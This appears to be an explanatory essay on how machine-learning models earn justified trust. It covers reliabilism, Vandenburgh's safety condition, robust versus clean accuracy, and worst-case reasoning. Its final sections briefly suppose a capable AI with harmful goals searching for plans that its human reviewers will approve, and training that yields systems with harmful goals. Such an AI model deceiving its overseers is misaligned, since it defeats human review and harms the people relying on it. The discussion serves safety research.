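According to the version of reliabilism that the philosopher Alvin Goldman developed, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a good espresso machine. One good cup could be luck, but if a reliable machine made it, the next cup will probably be good too.

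Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply this to computer simulations. A simulation carries out far too many steps for a person to check, so researchers can't justify its results by going through the calculation. Durán and Formanek argue that they can still be justified in believing the results if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time. They list four sources of evidence for this:

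- checks that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements
- robustness analysis
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- the judgement of experts

They use "robustness analysis" to mean comparing different models, not changing one model's inputs. Their example compares two epidemic simulations, one that represents individual people in Italy and one that divides the population into geographical cells. If two models this different give the same result, the result is less likely to come from a flaw in one of them. *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism* (Durán, 2023) later extended the theory to machine learning.

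Mishra (2021) also defends reliabilism in *Transparent AI*. According to Vandenburgh, Mishra's position implies that a model's use of sensible features and its ability to handle new data matter only as signs of reliable performance.

For a reliabilist, robustness is a means to accuracy in use. Suppose that model A is right about 95% of a hospital's patients with the present scanner and 60% with a new one, while model B is right about 90% and 88%. If the new scanner examines a tenth of the patients, A is right more often overall, 91.5% to 89.8%. If it examines a fifth of them, B is right more often, 89.6% to 88.0%. A reliabilist has no reason to choose B in the first case merely because its performance is more stable. But reliabilists don't value test accuracy for its own sake either, because a belief's justification depends on how often the model is right where people use it.

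*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) cites two pioneers of machine learning who also cared more about whether a model predicts well than whether it explains anything: Leo Breiman, who invented random forests, and Vladimir Vapnik, who co-created support vector machines. They wanted good predictions for new cases, so their view doesn't defend test accuracy as an end in itself. Ratti adds that whether prediction is enough depends on the aim. In cancer research, a model that nobody can interpret may sort tumours into types well, and biologists can check its groups against clinical and laboratory measurements. But the same model may not help explain how a tumour develops.

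Reliabilists also have to say which cases count towards the rate. Almost any image classifier is unreliable over all possible images, which include overturned buses and pure static. An average over the images it receives can also mislead. If a system is right 99% of the time for nine-tenths of its users and 65% of the time for the rest, its overall accuracy is 95.6%, which doesn't describe its reliability for either group. Grote and colleagues discuss a proposal to measure reliability only over inputs similar to the one in question. The range must be wide enough that a correct answer isn't an accident. Reliability then includes robustness to small changes, which makes the two views harder to tell apart.

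Grote and colleagues also doubt that Durán and Formanek's four sources of evidence work well for machine learning. Expert judgement and a history of successful use can support trust in a model only if the field has settled standards for using such models, and new models often disrupt those standards. Legal scholars, for example, still disagree about how much judges should rely on algorithmic estimates of risk.

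### Can a reliable model give the right answer for the wrong reason?

Vandenburgh thinks that reliability is not enough. In his main example, a hospital trains a model to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays. The images of patients with Covid come from one public collection and those of patients without it from another. The model does extremely well in tests, partly because the two collections show different amounts of space above the patient's shoulders. The example follows a real study by DeGrave and colleagues (2021). They made images that combined healthy lungs with background features from Covid patients, and the models they tested performed worse on them.

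A reliabilist can criticise this model if it does worse in the hospital than in the tests. Vandenburgh therefore imagines a version that stays accurate in use but still relies partly on the space above the shoulders. He argues that a doctor who believes its answers has justified and usually true beliefs, but does not *know* that they are true.

He compares this with two well-known cases. In the first, someone looks at a stopped clock at exactly the right moment and forms a true belief about the time, but only by luck. In the second, a court has to decide whether a company that operates 80% of a city's buses is liable for a bus crash. The figure makes it likely that one of the company's buses was involved, but most people think that alone isn't enough to hold it liable. Vandenburgh concludes that people should rely on a model without further checks only if they are in a position to know that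 its answers are correct. A doctor could still treat a less trustworthy model's answer as one piece of evidence among several.

To say what knowledge requires, he uses the *safety condition*, which several philosophers have defended. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. For a model's answer in an actual situation w, this means that

the answer is correct in every situation w′ where d(w, w′) < ε and the model gives the same answer

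Here d measures how different two situations are. The stopped clock fails this test, because it would have shown the same time a minute later.

The formula resembles the definition of robust accuracy, but it covers a different kind of failure. A model fails an attack test when a small change to the input alters its answer even though the correct class stays the same. It fails the safety condition when it would give the same answer in a similar situation where that answer is false. Tramèr and colleagues tested something closer to this second failure when they altered a handwritten digit until people read it differently and then checked whether the model's answer changed too. A model can have high robust accuracy and still fail such a test.

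Distance between situations also differs from distance between images. If a patient had stood a few centimetres to the left, the situation would have been almost the same, but many pixels would have changed. If a hacker had replaced a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a Covid patient's, the two images would be identical, but the situations would be very different. Vandenburgh has no formula for the distance between situations and relies on judgements about cases.

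### Which situations are similar enough?

In one of those cases, a model can't tell Covid from SARS. Suppose it answers "Covid" for 95% of patients with either disease and never for anyone else. About 99% of its "Covid" answers are correct in a hospital with 100 Covid patients and one SARS patient, but only two-thirds are correct if there are 50 SARS patients instead of one. Vandenburgh says that in a hospital where SARS is common, even the model's correct diagnoses of Covid are unsafe, because the patient could easily have had SARS instead.

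This case doesn't separate safety from reliability very well. A reliabilist who counts correct answers in that hospital will also conclude that nobody should trust the model there.

A better test is a model that distinguishes gulls from warblers by whether the picture contains water. Gulls usually appear near water, so the model could be very reliable. Vandenburgh still counts its answers as unsafe, because if someone replaced a gull with a warbler and left the background alone, the model would still answer "gull". A reliabilist can reply that warblers rarely appear over open water, so this situation couldn't easily have arisen. Vandenburgh admits that treating the bird and its background as independent is a choice that needs defending.

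His own account of similarity makes this reply hard to reject. He suggests that a situation counts as similar if its probability, given the model's answer, is above some threshold. If warblers make up only 1% of the birds that the model calls gulls, the answer "gull" is safe at any threshold above 1%. The disease model that always answers "healthy" is wrong about 2% of patients, so the threshold would have to be below 2% to exclude it. He doesn't say where the threshold should be. With a probability threshold, safety becomes very similar to requiring a high rate of correct answers where the model is used, which removes most of the difference between the two views.

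The safety condition doesn't require a model to ignore everything irrelevant. Suppose a model has to report whether x is 0 or 1 and also receives an irrelevant number y, which is 0 or 1. It calculates

z = x + 0.3xy

and answers "1" if z is above 0.5. When x is 0, z is 0, and when x is 1, z is 1 or 1.3, so the model is always right. A tool that explains the model's decisions might report that y influenced the result, but y can never make the answer wrong. Vandenburgh concludes that such tools can give a warning but cannot prove that an answer is unsafe.

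### Does knowledge require resistance to every attack?

Vandenburgh argues that it doesn't, because people don't meet that standard either. A skilled liar can deceive almost anyone, and a zoo could paint mules to look like zebras. Visitors to an ordinary zoo still know they are looking at zebras, because such tricks are so unlikely there.

In Vandenburgh's view, the likelihood of an attack where people use the model is what matters. If fake photographs become common on a website, visitors can no longer know that a photograph there is genuine just by looking at it, even if it is. The same applies to a model that often receives manipulated inputs. The people responsible for the model can either make it resist attacks or keep attackers away from it. Vandenburgh accepts that some systems need the stronger protection of resisting attacks. For example, a program that detects automated accounts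 on social media has to process whatever their owners post, and those owners have a strong incentive to improve their attacks.

Freiesleben and Grote similarly think that the kind of robustness worth having depends on what the model is for. Resistance to attacks may be essential for a self-driving car but irrelevant to an epidemiologist who uses a model to estimate the spread of a virus. The epidemiologist should worry more about people changing their behaviour in response to the model's predictions.

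The safety condition depends on how likely an error is, not on how much harm it would do. A one-in-a-million error is equally remote whether it mislabels a holiday photograph or shuts down a power station. An account of knowledge may not need to include the harm, but anyone deciding whether to use a system needs to consider it.

### Are both measures accuracy under different conditions?

On another view, there is no conflict between means and end because clean accuracy and robust accuracy are the same kind of quantity. Each is a share of correct answers, and only the inputs differ. To write robust accuracy in this way, let an attack rule a pick one allowed change for every image. Then

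robust accuracy = min over all attack rules a of P[ f(x + a(x, y)) = y ]

Under the worst rule for choosing changes, every image that has a harmful change gets one, so accuracy is the share of images that have none. This matches the usual definition of robust accuracy. The dispute is then about which conditions matter and whether to average over them or take the worst. A trade-off between the two measures is unsurprising, since a system can do well in some conditions and badly in others, as a tyre can grip well on dry roads and badly on snow.

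This view explains most of the practical disagreement. The museum cares about accuracy on its existing photographs, while a company that filters uploads from strangers cares about accuracy under attack. Each should choose the model that is most accurate under the conditions it expects, as in the break-even calculation for attack rates, and neither has to decide whether accuracy or robustness is more valuable in general.

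Some kinds of robustness can't be reduced to accuracy under any choice of test conditions, though. Freiesleben and Grote point out that people sometimes want a prediction to stay the same for reasons of fairness. A bank might require that changing only an applicant's recorded gender never changes its model's decision. If gender helps predict who repays a loan, meeting this requirement can make the model less accurate for men and women alike. The bank wants this stability because it considers the alternative unfair.

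### When one failure can't be undone

Some AI safety researchers argue that good average performance is not enough for very powerful systems, because a single failure could do irreversible damage. Training that lowers the average error gives little assurance that a system will perform well on rare inputs or in conditions unlike those in training.

Suppose system A completes 99.9% of its tasks correctly, but one in 100 of its errors is irreversible. System B completes 98% correctly, but one in 100,000 of its errors is irreversible. Over 100,000 tasks, A has a 63% chance of at least one irreversible error and B has a 2% chance, so B is much less dangerous despite its lower accuracy.

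In this example, developers can choose B by comparing averages, without worst-case reasoning, if they give irreversible failures enough weight. But it is hard to find out how rare such failures are. If a system completes 100,000 test tasks without an irreversible failure, developers can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about three in 100,000. Both A and B are below that rate, so the test might not distinguish them. To show that B is as safe as described, developers would need about 15 million tasks without such a failure, under the same conditions as in use. So researchers also look for ways to search for failures deliberately, prove that certain failures can't happen, or inspect a system's internal workings.

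One approach to robustness accepts *benign* failures, in which a system is merely incompetent. It aims to rule out, under all conditions, *malign* failures, in which the system uses its abilities to do something harmful.

### Different reasons to assume the worst

People who assume the worst in discussions of AI safety may do so for quite different reasons, and an objection that refutes one reason may not apply to another.

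Even rare failures matter when an opponent is looking for them. If a capable AI system with harmful goals searches for a plan that its human reviewers will approve, the rarity of plans that are both harmful and convincing doesn't protect the reviewers, because the system is searching for exactly those. The same reasoning justifies robust accuracy as a measure when attackers choose the inputs.

In other cases there is no opponent, but most of the possible outcomes are bad. For instance, most of the systems a training process could produce might have harmful goals. The chance of a good result then depends on how likely training is to produce each system. If half of the systems were harmless and training were equally likely to produce any of them, that chance would be one half, whereas an opponent who could choose the system would always pick a harmful one.

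Cryptographers design codes as if somebody were intercepting every message, because a code that is secure under that assumption is also secure in easier conditions. The assumption isn't a prediction, so the fact that usually nobody is intercepting messages is not an objection to it.

A project can also have many unlikely ways to fail. If it has 100 independent ones, each with a 1% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is 63%. A critic may be right that each danger is far-fetched, but developers still have good reason to deal with them.

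Finally, some researchers concentrate on bad scenarios because they think their work will make the most difference there. If the chance of success p follows an S-shaped logistic curve as more work is done, the benefit of a little extra work is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. Extra work therefore helps most when the outcome is in doubt, so an optimist should plan for conditions worse than expected and a pessimist for conditions better than expected. This argument does not support planning for the worst possible case.

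### Objections to worst-case guarantees

No system that learns from data can be guaranteed to perform well under all conditions. Freiesleben and Grote cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that some conditions will always make a model's performance drop. Developers therefore have to limit either the conditions under which they aim for good performance or the kinds of failure they try to rule out, for example by ruling out only malign failures.

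Aiming for the best worst case can also produce a useless system if no system performs acceptably in the worst case. The system with the best worst case may then be one that does nothing, just as the most robust classifier in Zhang and colleagues' example of alternating strips always gives the same answer. A system with acceptable worst-case performance is also acceptable on average, because its average performance is never lower than its worst.

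Each method of ruling out disasters has a weakness. Searching for failures and training the system on them can leave some undiscovered. If each new failure took twice as long to find as the one before, the twenty-first would take about a million times as long as the first. A mathematical proof needs an exact definition of the harm to be ruled out, and nobody can yet define most of the harms that matter that exactly. Inspecting a system's internal workings may reveal some dangers, but researchers can't be sure they would recognise all of them.

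A weaker standard is to require good performance in all but a small share of cases. Engineers who run large websites do this when they measure how long the slowest 1% of requests take, and Robey and colleagues apply the same idea to image classifiers with their probabilistic criterion. This standard suits a website because a slow page does no lasting harm, but it offers little protection if a failure in any one of the ignored cases could be irreversible.
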